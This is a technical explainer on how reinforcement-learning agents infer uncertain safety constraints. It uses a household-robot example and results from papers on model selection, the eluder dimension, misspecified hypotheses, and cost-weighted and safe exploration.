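Some extra regret is unavoidable even with two candidates. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) proves that no selector can guarantee a total regret below the order of $\sqrt{T}/\log T$, even if one of the learners has no regret. In the proof, the other learner improves so fast that the gap between them closes before there is enough evidence to tell them apart. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) proves that a selector can do worse than the best learner would alone if it isn't given that learner's regret in advance and can't choose actions itself. Both proofs use two learners,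 so they don't show that the extra regret must grow in proportion to $M$.

### Evidence about many candidates at once

One answer from the owner can rule out many candidates. Suppose the robot must keep a minimum distance from a vase, and the candidates are the whole numbers of centimetres from 1 to 1,024. If the robot asks whether 512 cm is far enough, either answer leaves 512 candidates. Nine more questions that each halve the remaining candidates leave one, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the robot instead asked about one distance at a time, such as "Is the minimum exactly 300 cm?", it could need 1,023 answers.

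Doubling the number of candidates adds one question if each question halves the set, but doubles the number of questions if each one tests a single candidate. Mistakes in the answers increase the number of questions needed without changing this pattern. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, independently each time, each answer carries about half as much information, so the robot needs roughly twice as many answers.

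Halving works only if there are questions that split the remaining candidates in half. For the robot's original four candidates, each question separates only one candidate from the rest: the carpet question separates C0, the tiles question C2, and the yard question C3. If C1 is the true rule, the robot needs all three answers to confirm it. The same three answers could also identify any of the eight possible sets of forbidden routes, so the designer could double the list to eight candidates and the robot would still need at most three questions.

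Each demonstration also provides evidence about all the candidates at once. Given how often the owner acts at random, a trip over the tiles favours C1 over C0 by about 8 to 1. If C0 were the only alternative and both started out equally likely, two trips would bring C1 above 95%. With a thousand alternatives that each predict the owner's behaviour as badly as C0, five trips would be enough. But trips over the tiles never count against an alternative such as C3. A single candidate that predicts the same behaviour as the true constraint can therefore make learning harder than a thousand that predict something else.

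### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension of a set of candidates is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action can reveal something that the earlier ones did not. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) use it in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* to study an agent that has to learn a safety rule while obeying it.

More precisely, let $\mathcal F$ be the candidate set, and let each candidate $f$ assign a number to every action $a$, with values above zero forbidden. A new action $a$ is informative at scale $\epsilon$ if two candidates $f$ and $f'$ satisfy

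$$\sqrt{\sum_{i}\left(f(a_i) - f'(a_i)\right)^2} \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(a) - f'(a) > \epsilon,$$

where the sum covers the earlier actions $a_i$. The two candidates nearly agree on everything the agent has tried but disagree about what comes next. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is informative, at some scale no smaller than the chosen one.

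Sridharan and Yoo state that for a finite set this length is at most $|\mathcal F| - 1$. For yes-or-no rules, this is because each informative action splits a group of candidates that earlier actions left together, and a set of $|\mathcal F|$ candidates can split at most $|\mathcal F| - 1$ times. The robot's four candidates reach this limit of three, since carpet, tiles and yard are all informative.

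For rules with graded costs, the limit depends on how the eluder dimension is defined. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) prove the bound of $|\mathcal F| - 1$ in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* for a version that compares each candidate only with the true one. The original version compares all pairs, as Sridharan and Yoo do. Its limit is the number of pairs, which some sets of candidates reach. With 13 candidates, the limit is 12 for the first version and 78 for the original.

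The eluder dimension describes the worst order of questions. For the 1,024 distances it is 1,023, because a robot that asked about 1,023 cm, then 1,022 cm, and so on would remove only one candidate with each "yes". Ten well-chosen questions would be enough.

A related measure, the star number, does not depend on the order of the actions. It requires each action in the collection to rule out a wrong candidate that none of the others rules out. For nested thresholds such as the distances, the star number is 2, however long the list. If the true minimum is 300 cm, two answers confirm it, one that 300 cm is enough and one that 299 cm isn't. The robot's four candidates have a star number of 3, so by this measure they are harder to tell apart than a thousand nested distances.

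### Learning the rule without breaking it

Sridharan and Yoo's agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe. In each round it does the following:

1. It keeps the candidates that fit the feedback so far.
2. It forms an optimistic set, containing every action that at least one remaining candidate allows, and a pessimistic set, containing only actions that all of them allow.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm recommends an action from the optimistic set.
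4. The agent converts this recommendation into an action from the pessimistic set, carries it out, and receives a noisy signal about the constraint.

With high probability the agent never breaks the rule. For a finite candidate set with eluder dimension $|\mathcal F| - 1$, the regret that comes from not knowing the rule is at most of the order of

$$\kappa\sqrt{T\,(|\mathcal F|-1)\log|\mathcal F|}.$$

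The number $\kappa$ measures how much the agent loses by acting safely, relative to how much its safe actions can reveal about the rule. Going from five to 13 candidates multiplies this expression by about 2.2, or by 3.5 if the eluder dimension is as large as the number of pairs. The result covers one-step decisions in which the agent also learns the loss it would have incurred from every other action. Sridharan and Yoo leave reinforcement learning to future work.

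The value of $\kappa$ can matter far more than the number of candidates. None of the robot's three routes is allowed by all four candidates, so the robot can't safely start. If the owner says the tiles are allowed, this rules out C2. C0, C1 and C3 all allow the tiles, so further trips over them reveal nothing, and the robot can never add a route. If C0 is the true rule, the robot loses 2 points on every trip. Sridharan and Yoo prove that an agent's regret grows in proportion to $T$ whenever the actions it knows are safe can't reveal any more safe actions and a better safe action exists outside them. This can happen even with only two candidates.

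For a finite list of actions, they avoid the problem by assuming that any two candidates' costs differ by at least $\Delta_0$ on some action in the initial safe set. Then $\kappa$ is at most $1/\Delta_0$. A yes-or-no signal can't meet this condition, because it is "yes" for the safe actions under every candidate. The robot would need a graded signal, such as a sensor whose reading on the tiles depends on which rule is true.

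An agent that may break the rule occasionally can follow the recommendations from the optimistic set directly. Its total violation then has a similar limit, but without the factor $\kappa$. If the feedback contains no errors, each violation rules out at least one candidate that allowed the action, so there are at most $|\mathcal F| - 1$ violations. The robot would cross the carpet once, learn that the owner forbids it, and drop C0.

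### Nesting and shared data

When learners share data, the number that can train on a whole episode depends on how the candidate constraints are nested, because a looser constraint allows every action taken under a tighter one. In the tutoring experiment of Mu and colleagues, eight learners with looser constraints could use all of an episode generated under the chart with 75 dependencies. In Lunar Lander, only two learners could use all of an episode generated under a single pilot's policy.

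An agent that follows tight rules in its early episodes produces data that more of its learners can use, but those data include no examples of actions that only the loose rules allow.

If the learners share a model of the environment, the number of candidates can matter even less. Once the agent knows the rewards and transitions, it can calculate the best policy under each constraint without running another episode, so a longer list mostly adds computing time. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) analyse an agent that learns such a model. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{d_K d_E T}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class of possible environments and $d_K$ is another measure of that class's size. Neither depends on the number of candidate constraints.

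Osband and Van Roy also show that the eluder dimension never exceeds the number of possible inputs, and that for linear models it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The film simulator has 3,125 state-action pairs, but its rewards follow a linear formula with ten coefficients for each of five genres. The learner used this structure, so it had only 50 reward parameters to estimate, whichever rules were on the list. Neural-network learners without a shared model have no comparable guarantee. Sharing their stored steps reduces the experience needed per candidate, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

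### When another candidate is worth adding

Under regret balancing, adding a candidate reduces total return by about as much as the best learner loses while learning. Suppose that loss is $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, and that a new candidate has a 10% chance of raising the return by 0.2 per episode. Its expected benefit is about $0.02T$, which exceeds the loss once $T$ is above 2,500. An agent that will run for 400 episodes should leave the candidate out, since it would lose 20 and gain an expected 8. Over 10,000 episodes, it would lose 100 and gain an expected 200.

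This calculation changes if the list already includes a learner with no restrictions, because a new policy restriction then can't raise the final return. It can only reduce the return lost while the unrestricted learner explores, and that benefit stops growing once the unrestricted learner performs as well as the restricted one.

When the agent learns a safety requirement from answers to its questions, each extra candidate adds at most one question. It adds none if the questions the agent would ask anyway distinguish it from the other candidates. A candidate that no available evidence can distinguish from the others also adds no questions, but it leaves the agent uncertain about which candidate is correct.

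A new candidate also helps more if it is likely to be right when the others are wrong. Afshar and Pacchiano prove a result of this kind for copies of one learning algorithm with different random seeds. If a single run fails 30% of the time and runs fail independently, three copies all fail only 2.7% of the time, and the selector can otherwise choose one that works. Constraints written by the same designer are unlikely to fail independently. For example, all 12 film rules in Mu and colleagues' experiment count genres, so if viewers cared about variety in length or mood instead, a thirteenth rule about genres would probably fail too.

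## What happens when no candidate is correct

An agent can usually recover from one wrong candidate on a list, because low returns or evidence about the rule eventually count against it. When the correct constraint isn't on the list, the same methods still choose a candidate, because they only rank the candidates against each other.

### Certainty about the wrong rule

Suppose the owner's rule is still C1, but the designer listed only C0 and C2, with equal priors. The owner drives over the tiles once. C2 forbids that trip, so its likelihood is zero. C0 gives the trip a probability of 0.1185, and its posterior is 100% because no other candidate is left. The robot therefore acts as if it may go anywhere, and it crosses the carpet.

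More demonstrations can't correct this because C0 allows every trip the owner will ever make. Twenty trips over the tiles have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-19}$ under C0, but Bayes' rule divides by the total over all candidates, so this factor cancels and C0's posterior probability stays at 100%.

Direct questions don't correct the posterior either, because the robot's conclusion then depends on which question it happens to ask more often. If the owner answers correctly nine times out of ten, a "no" about the carpet favours C2 by 9 to 1, and a "yes" about the tiles favours C0 by 9 to 1. After one of each, the candidates are tied. After two such answers about the carpet and one about the tiles, C2 is at 90%, and with the numbers reversed, C0 is at 90%.

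### The unrestricted option as a safeguard

For policy restrictions, the designer can fix this by adding C0 to the list. Every policy satisfies C0, so the list always contains a candidate that allows the best policy. C0 can also serve as the one well-specified learner that regret balancing assumes, provided its base algorithm learns as well as the designer claims.

Suppose the robot's rules are only advice and the list is C1 and C2. Both forbid the carpet, so the robot can never earn more than 8 per episode. Adding C0 lets it reach 10, but it must first try the two bad rules for some episodes to learn that C0 is better. If C0's learner has already mastered the carpet, the exploration bonus in CSRL would give C1 about 170 of the first 10,000 episodes and C2 about 30, even without elimination. The robot would lose roughly 500 points out of a possible 100,000. The loss is larger while C0's learner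 is still struggling, because the bad rules then look better than they are.

### The HIV treatment simulator

Mu and colleagues tried this safeguard in a simulator of HIV treatment. At each of 200 steps, the program chooses one of four treatments based on six measures of the patient's health. It earns reward for keeping the patient healthy and loses some for using drugs.

They learned the best policy for each of three groups of simulated patients and then used those policies as advice for treating a new group. There are seven candidates. Three each require the program to copy a different group's policy exactly, three more each let it choose between the two best actions for a group, and the seventh imposes no restriction. The table shows how many episodes each method needed, averaged over 20 runs.

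| Share of highest return | CSRL | SSBAS | No restrictions | Best restriction known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 97% | 940 | over 15,000 | 11,000 | 0 |

It's unclear which version of the simulator these counts come from, because Mu and colleagues ran three and their table has a single row for HIV. They describe the first version in the main text as a case where every restriction is suboptimal and the unrestricted option is best, but they say in the appendix that they built the third version for that purpose. The counts can't come from the second version, in which one restriction was far better than the rest, because SSBAS did almost as well as CSRL there.

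The last column doesn't fit a list of bad restrictions. A learner with the best restriction reached 97% of the highest return without any training, so at least one borrowed policy was nearly as good as the best one found. The row may describe the first version, in which case the main text is wrong about it. Or every restriction may have been suboptimal, with the best one falling short by less than 3%. Either way, the counts don't measure recovery from a list in which every restriction is poor.

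For the third version, Mu and colleagues give learning curves but no episode counts. They report that CSRL quickly eliminated the restrictions and achieved good performance, and that it would not have achieved it quickly without eliminating them.

Without elimination, learning can be much slower even with the safeguard. SSBAS had the unrestricted option on its list and still took almost five times as many episodes to reach 90% as the unrestricted learner on its own. The comparison between CSRL and the unrestricted learner is weaker, because the margin of error on the 11,000 episodes at 97% is 9,700 and the exploration settings differed, as they did in the tutoring experiment. The probability of a random action halved after about 70 updates for restricted learners and after about 6,900 for the unrestricted one.

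### Why the safeguard fails for a safety requirement

If the rules are safety requirements, C0 is the most dangerous candidate. An agent that picks the candidate with the highest return will choose C0 whenever obeying the true rule lowers the return. An agent that learns from demonstrations can never rule C0 out, because it allows every trip. Each mistake in the other candidates therefore makes the robot more likely to choose C0.

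Giving C0 a very low prior helps only while another candidate remains possible. In the example with C0 and C2, one trip over the tiles would still raise the probability of C0 from a prior of one in a million to a posterior of 100%.

C0 also hides the error in the list, because it allows every demonstration. If C2 were the only candidate, the first trip over the tiles would contradict it, and the robot could tell that its list was wrong.

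The opposite safeguard, adding a candidate that forbids every route so that the robot stays where it is, doesn't work. The first demonstration of any trip eliminates that candidate, and it never produces the highest return. A safe fallback therefore has to be kept separate from the list of candidates, and the robot should use it when no candidate fits.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

A robot can reject the correct rule even when it is one of the candidates, because another of its assumptions is wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

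Constraint inference is especially prone to this error. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a constraint removes trips from the set the demonstrator chooses among, so anything else that removes a trip looks like a constraint. Suppose the owner has no rule but doesn't know there is a way across the carpet. The owner takes the tiles, and each trip favours C1 over C0 by 8 to 1, so the robot will become certain of a prohibition that doesn't exist.

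Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the best option is in both sets or only in the robot's, and by how the two sets overlap. They leave out cases where the person chooses an option outside the robot's set, since those are easy to detect.

They tested each class in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best available route, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long trips. For each class and grid, they drew six random pairs of sets. The table shows the robot's loss in return compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, where a negative loss means the error helped.

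| Class | Best option is in | Robot's assumed set | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both sets | part of the person's | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | both sets | contains the person's | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | both sets | overlaps partly | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | the robot's only | contains the person's | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | the robot's only | overlaps partly | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The three classes in which the person had access to the best option did no clear harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss for A1 and A2 together is exactly zero. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the loss, so the gains and losses cancel when each pair is as likely as its reverse. The loss for any particular robot may still be positive.

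In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone knows only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every alternative the robot considers is shorter and has even less lava, the robot infers that the person wants long trips through lava. The average loss for B3 is uncertain because one of the 24 cases had a loss of 24.7. Without that case, the mean would fall to about 1.1.

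In a fifth grid, a more realistic error also caused a loss, in this case 0.67. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered a lava-free route ending elsewhere.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A robot inferring prohibitions will then err toward caution, sometimes treating a route the person overlooked as forbidden, as in the carpet example (class B2). A robot that assumed too few options could miss a real rule. If it thought the owner had never considered the carpet, C0 and C1 would both give a tile trip a probability of 95%, so the robot couldn't tell them apart however many tile trips it saw.

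### Wrong models of the demonstrator

The robot also needs a model of how a person's aims lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Suppose the learner assumes that a reward $R$ produces the policy $f(R)$, while the person's true reward $R^*$ actually produces $g(R^*)$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_H$ for which

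$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $R_H$ is always close enough to $R^*$. "Close enough" can mean that both rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes the person optimises perfectly is not robust to any error, even by the looser standard. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$, the number that measures how closely the person pursues return.

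These results concern exact agreement. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate instead measure the size of the error, and conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the model of behaviour from data rather than assuming one. It cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone generally can't reveal both a person's reward and how that person acts on it, so learning both requires further information.

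A wrong $\beta$ does more harm in constraint inference than in reward inference. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward. But most constraint inference treats the reward as known, so the reward's scale can't adjust and the error ends up in the inferred constraint.

Suppose the owner has no rule and acts erratically, with $\beta = 0.1$, while the robot assumes $\beta = 1$. The owner avoids the carpet on 59% of trips, and the robot counts each of those trips as 8-to-1 evidence for C1 over C0. About one time in five, the first three trips all avoid the carpet, and the robot then considers C1 roughly 500 times as probable as C0. In this case, the next trip over the carpet corrects the error.

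The robot may also be unable to do what the demonstrator does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners none of whose policies can match the expert's. A common shortcut is to start practice from states the expert visited, but the learner may learn to act well from those states and still be unable to reach them. In simulated control tasks, practice worked better when it started from states that the best achievable policy would visit. Similarly, if C2 confines the robot to the yard, it gains nothing from practising on the tiles because it won't go there.

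### Wrong models of the environment

None of the standard models that Skalse and Abate examined in 2022 is robust to wrong assumptions about where actions lead. They note that this result may not hold if the learner already knows a good deal about the reward, which is the case in most constraint inference. But the problem can remain even then, as the robot example shows.

Suppose the owner wants the carpet kept clean and takes the yard because the tiles are wet and the robot might skid onto the carpet. After one such trip, a robot that thinks the tiles are dry gives C2 a posterior of 95%. C2 predicts the trip perfectly, so there is no sign of a mistake, and the robot will keep avoiding the tiles after they dry.

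A change in the environment can also make an agent break a constraint it has learned correctly. Under the soft constraint described earlier, the robot takes the carpet in a quarter of episodes and the tiles in the rest, so its expected cost is 0.25. If it skids onto the carpet on 30% of its tile trips, the expected cost rises to 0.475.

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, train the agent against a set $\mathcal P$ of possible environments. Leaving out discounting, the problem is

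$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{p \in \mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{p,\pi}\!\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{p' \in \mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{p',\pi}\!\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \kappa.$$

The agent maximises its return in the environment where return is lowest, while keeping its cost within the limit in the environment where cost is highest. If the robot allows for skids on up to 30% of tile trips, and skids don't affect reward, it should take the tiles five times in six and the yard otherwise, which earns 7.5 and stays within the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the approach on six simulated control tasks, changing properties such as the length of a pole or a walker's thigh. The robust agents performed better under these changes than ordinary constrained agents.

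Sun, He and colleagues (2024) object in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that this method doesn't guarantee that an update improves worst-case performance. Their algorithm first improves the worst-case return and then adjusts the policy to satisfy the constraint in every environment in the set. They prove bounds on the change in return and on the constraint violation at each update.

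The set of candidate environments can also be misspecified. If the robot in the example skids on 40% of tile trips, its cost is 0.33, which again exceeds the limit.

### Testing whether any candidate fits

To detect that its list is wrong, the robot needs a measure of absolute fit, which is how well a candidate predicts the data regardless of how the others do. Standard constraint inference doesn't provide one. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe its aim as finding the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and some set will do that even if every set fits poorly.

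A simple test is to compute how often a candidate would produce data at least as surprising as what the robot saw. With C0 and C2 on the list, a trip over the tiles leaves only C0. Under C0, the owner would avoid the carpet on 12.4% of trips, so one such trip is only weak evidence against it. Two in a row would happen 1.5% of the time, and three 0.2%. With a threshold of 1%, the robot would reject C0 after three trips, even though its posterior is still 100%.

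If the divergence in Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule stays large even under the best candidate constraint, that could also be a sign that no candidate is correct, provided there are enough demonstrations to estimate the divergence reliably.

A good fit doesn't show that a rule is correct. If the list were C0 and C3, trips over the tiles would fit C3 perfectly, and the test would detect no problem until the owner used the yard. The test also depends on the model of the demonstrator. It can reject the combination of C0 and $\beta = 1$, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

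Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this dependence into a detector. Instead of fixing $\beta$, the robot infers it together with the person's objective $\theta$. If some objective explains the person's behaviour well, the person looks purposeful and $\beta$ is high. If none does, the behaviour looks random under every objective. The robot raises a flag when

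$$\arg\max_\beta\ b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad\text{for every } \theta,$$

where $b$ is the robot's posterior and $\epsilon$ is a threshold the designer chooses.

One example is a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The arm's possible objectives involve only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of staying close to the table gave high probability to the right objective and a high $\beta$. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which the arm could not represent, spread the probability over all objectives at the lowest values of $\beta$.

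The same calculation applies to the household robot. If the owner always takes the tiles and C0 is the only surviving candidate, the best-fitting $\beta$ is about 0.08. An owner with that $\beta$ would pick almost at random and take the tiles 34% of the time. If C1 were on the list, the owner would look like a nearly perfect optimiser.

A low $\beta$ could also mean that the owner really is erratic. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing objective for noise, especially when the list is long enough for some candidate to explain each piece of behaviour fairly well. They expect that only much more input would reveal the problem, because eventually no single candidate can explain all of it. Consistent behaviour can also help reveal it, since an owner with a $\beta$ of 0.08 and no rule would take the tiles ten times in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts.

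For physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves, they use a faster estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. $\hat\beta$ is high when the person pushes straight towards the table, because that is an efficient way to lower the cup, and low when the push is mostly sideways but happens to lower it.

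In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the arm's model included only distance from the table. With a fixed $\beta$, the arm learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. With the estimated $\beta$, it largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly.

Ignoring input that no candidate explains is reasonable when the person is expressing a preference and the arm's original plan is harmless. It is risky when the person is conveying a safety requirement, because the push may be the only evidence of the missing rule. Bobu and colleagues also suggest having the robot stop and ask for clarification. Freedman and colleagues recommend reverting to a safe baseline policy when a person does something the robot thought impossible. For the household robot, that would mean waiting at the start until the owner or designer adds C1 to the list.

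## The costs of forbidding too much and too little

An agent that has to act before it knows the rule can forbid too much or too little, and one mistake is usually worse than the other. A robot that waits for someone to correct its list breaks no rules, but it gives up the 8 points per episode that it could earn on the tiles. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how bad a violation would be.

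### Return lost and harm done

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the correct constraint, and $\pi_C$ the best policy under the constraint $C$ that the agent imposes. Let $N(\pi)$ be the average number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ breaks the correct constraint, and let $v$ be the harm from one violation, measured in points of return. The loss per episode from imposing $C$ is

$$L(C) = \underbrace{V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_C)}_{\text{return lost}} \;+\; \underbrace{v\,N(\pi_C)}_{\text{harm}}.$$

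The owner would give up at most $v$ points to prevent one violation. Suppose $v = 20$ and C1 is correct. Imposing C2 loses 3 points of return and does no harm, and imposing C3 loses nothing. Imposing C0 gains 2 points of return and does 20 points of harm, a net loss of 18. Leaving the carpet open therefore loses six times as much as closing the tiles.

If the tiles are certainly allowed and the carpet is forbidden with probability $q$, a trip over the carpet is worth $10 - qv$ on average and a trip over the tiles is worth 8. Avoiding the carpet is better when

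$$qv > 2.$$

With $v = 20$, the robot should avoid the carpet if the probability that it is forbidden is above 10%. If C0 has a probability of 80% and C1 of 20%, crossing the carpet is worth only 6, so the robot should act on C1 even though C0 is more probable. With $v = 3$, the threshold rises to 67%, so the robot should cross even if the carpet is 60% likely to be forbidden.

Suppose C0 and C1 start out equally likely, and the owner, who answers correctly nine times out of ten, says that the robot may cross the carpet. The probability that the carpet is forbidden falls to 10%, so with $v = 20$ the two routes tie. A second, independent "yes" lowers it to 1.2%, and the robot should cross.

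Picking the most probable candidate from demonstrations tends to give a rule that forbids too much, which is often the less serious mistake. But this is a coincidence, because the likelihood of a demonstration doesn't depend on $v$.

### Three ways to act while uncertain

Suppose the robot has ruled out C3 and assigns probabilities of 60% to C0, 35% to C1 and 5% to C2. With $v = 20$, three ways of using these probabilities lead to three different routes.

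| Way of acting | Route | Return | Chance of a violation | Expected harm | Return minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every candidate still possible | yard | 5 | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Obey the most probable candidate | carpet | 10 | 40% | 8 | 2 |
| Weigh expected costs | tiles | 8 | 5% | 1 | 7 |

Obeying the most probable candidate does worst because it ignores how harmful a violation is. Weighing expected costs requires a value for $v$, but a rough one may be enough. Here the tiles are the best route for any $v$ between about 6 and 60. Above 60, even a 5% chance of a violation is too much, so the robot takes the yard, as it would if it obeyed every candidate.

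Weighing costs has a drawback when the rule is a safety requirement. Suppose an urgent delivery adds 20 points to the carpet route. Even if the carpet is 99% likely to be forbidden, crossing it is worth $30 - 19.8 = 10.2$, more than the tiles. Yet if the robot were certain the owner forbids it, it would have to stay off no matter how much the delivery was worth. A designer can avoid this jump between 99% and certainty by capping the risk, for example by ruling out any action that is more than 5% likely to be forbidden. The robot then maximises return among the remaining actions.

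Obeying every candidate constraint resembles the robust training of Mankowitz and colleagues, in which the agent must stay within its cost limit in every environment it considers possible. They acknowledge that their robust agents may be overly conservative about the constraint. In the earlier example, a robot that allowed for skids on 30% of its tile trips earned 7.5 per episode. If the tiles are always dry, it could have earned 8.5 within the same limit, so its caution lowers its reward by one point per episode.

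### When every route is closed

Obeying every candidate constraint can leave the robot with nothing to do. C2 already forbids the carpet and the tiles. If C3 returns to the list with a probability of just 1%, taken from C1, it forbids the yard too, and the robot has to stay where it is. A robot that weighed expected harm against reward would still take the tiles and earn 7 points after subtracting that harm.

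Longer lists make this more likely. If each candidate independently forbids a given action one time in ten, five candidates would all allow the action 59% of the time, but 13 would do so only 25% of the time.

*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) describes the same problem for a supervisor, a program that disables some of an agent's actions. If the supervisor disables every action before the agent reaches its goal, the agent is deadlocked and the episode ends early, even though everything the agent has done so far satisfies the rule. Stopping is harmless for the household robot but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

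The robot could ignore any candidate with a probability below, say, 2%. In the example, this would reopen the yard, with an expected harm of 0.2 points per trip if $v = 20$. The designer could also choose a fallback action in advance for cases where the remaining candidates rule out every action.

### Why over-inclusive rules are hard to correct

If the robot crosses a forbidden carpet, the owner will probably object, and the robot will learn of its mistake. If it wrongly obeys C2, it never drives over the tiles, so it gets no evidence that they are allowed. It loses 3 points in every episode, and after seven episodes the total loss exceeds the harm from one violation.

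The robot could test a prohibition by breaking it. Suppose the tiles are known to be allowed, the carpet is 40% likely to be forbidden, and the owner always objects to a violation. With $v = 20$, one trip over the carpet earns 2 points on average, compared with 8 for the tiles, so the test loses 6 points on average. If the carpet turns out to be allowed, which is 60% likely, the robot gains 2 extra points in each later episode. The average gain is therefore 1.2 points per episode, which makes up the expected loss in five episodes.

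Over 100 further episodes, the test would be worthwhile even if a violation did 300 points of harm. An agent with a long future has more reason to break a possible rule, because it has longer to use what it learns. This may be tolerable when the possible harm is to a carpet, but not when it is a collision. Asking the owner would give the agent the same information without the risk. If nobody is available to ask, the agent needs to learn about untried actions from actions it already knows to be safe.

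### Exploring while keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) presents an early method for safe exploration that defines safety as being able to return home. The paper points out that most exploration methods assumed an agent could eventually recover from any mistake, which isn't true of a helicopter that can crash or a rover that can slide into a crater.

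Their agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ brings the agent home from } S_T)\right] \ge \delta.$$

The return policy has to be the same whichever environment is real. Suppose a door locks behind the robot, and the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A way back certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which side to take and may get trapped. Candidate constraints can create the same difficulty. C2 allows the yard and C3 allows the tiles, so the robot has a permitted route under either rule, but no single route is permitted under both.

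Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states and actions isn't enough to define this kind of safety. A safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state and differ only in how often they take it. Planning with the average of the possible environments fails too, because it can make an unsafe policy look safe.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain step, so that its estimate of the chance of getting home is never too high. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets the condition. However, it rejects some safe policies. In one small grid, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

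The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Required chance of getting back | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
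|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety condition learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. For the rover with a safety condition, raising the required chance from 70% to 98% reduced what it learned by almost four fifths, and at 100% it could not explore at all. A rover that planned with the average environment did as badly as the one with no safety condition, even with a required chance of 98%.

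These figures don't account for the loss of a rover. If the rover's actual chance of not getting stranded equaled the required chance, requiring 70% instead of 98% would gain 28,295 units of information but raise the risk of getting stranded by 28 percentage points. That would be worthwhile only if a rover were worth less than about 101,000 units, almost three times what the rover learned at 70%. The real risk over a mission could also be higher than the allowed risk, because the limit applies to each plan and the rover makes a new plan after every step.

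### Widening a region known to be safe

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover is uncertain where its moves will lead. The agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) knows where its moves lead but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the agent must stay in states where $g(s)$ is at least a known threshold $h$. The candidate set contains every function $g$ that is smooth enough.

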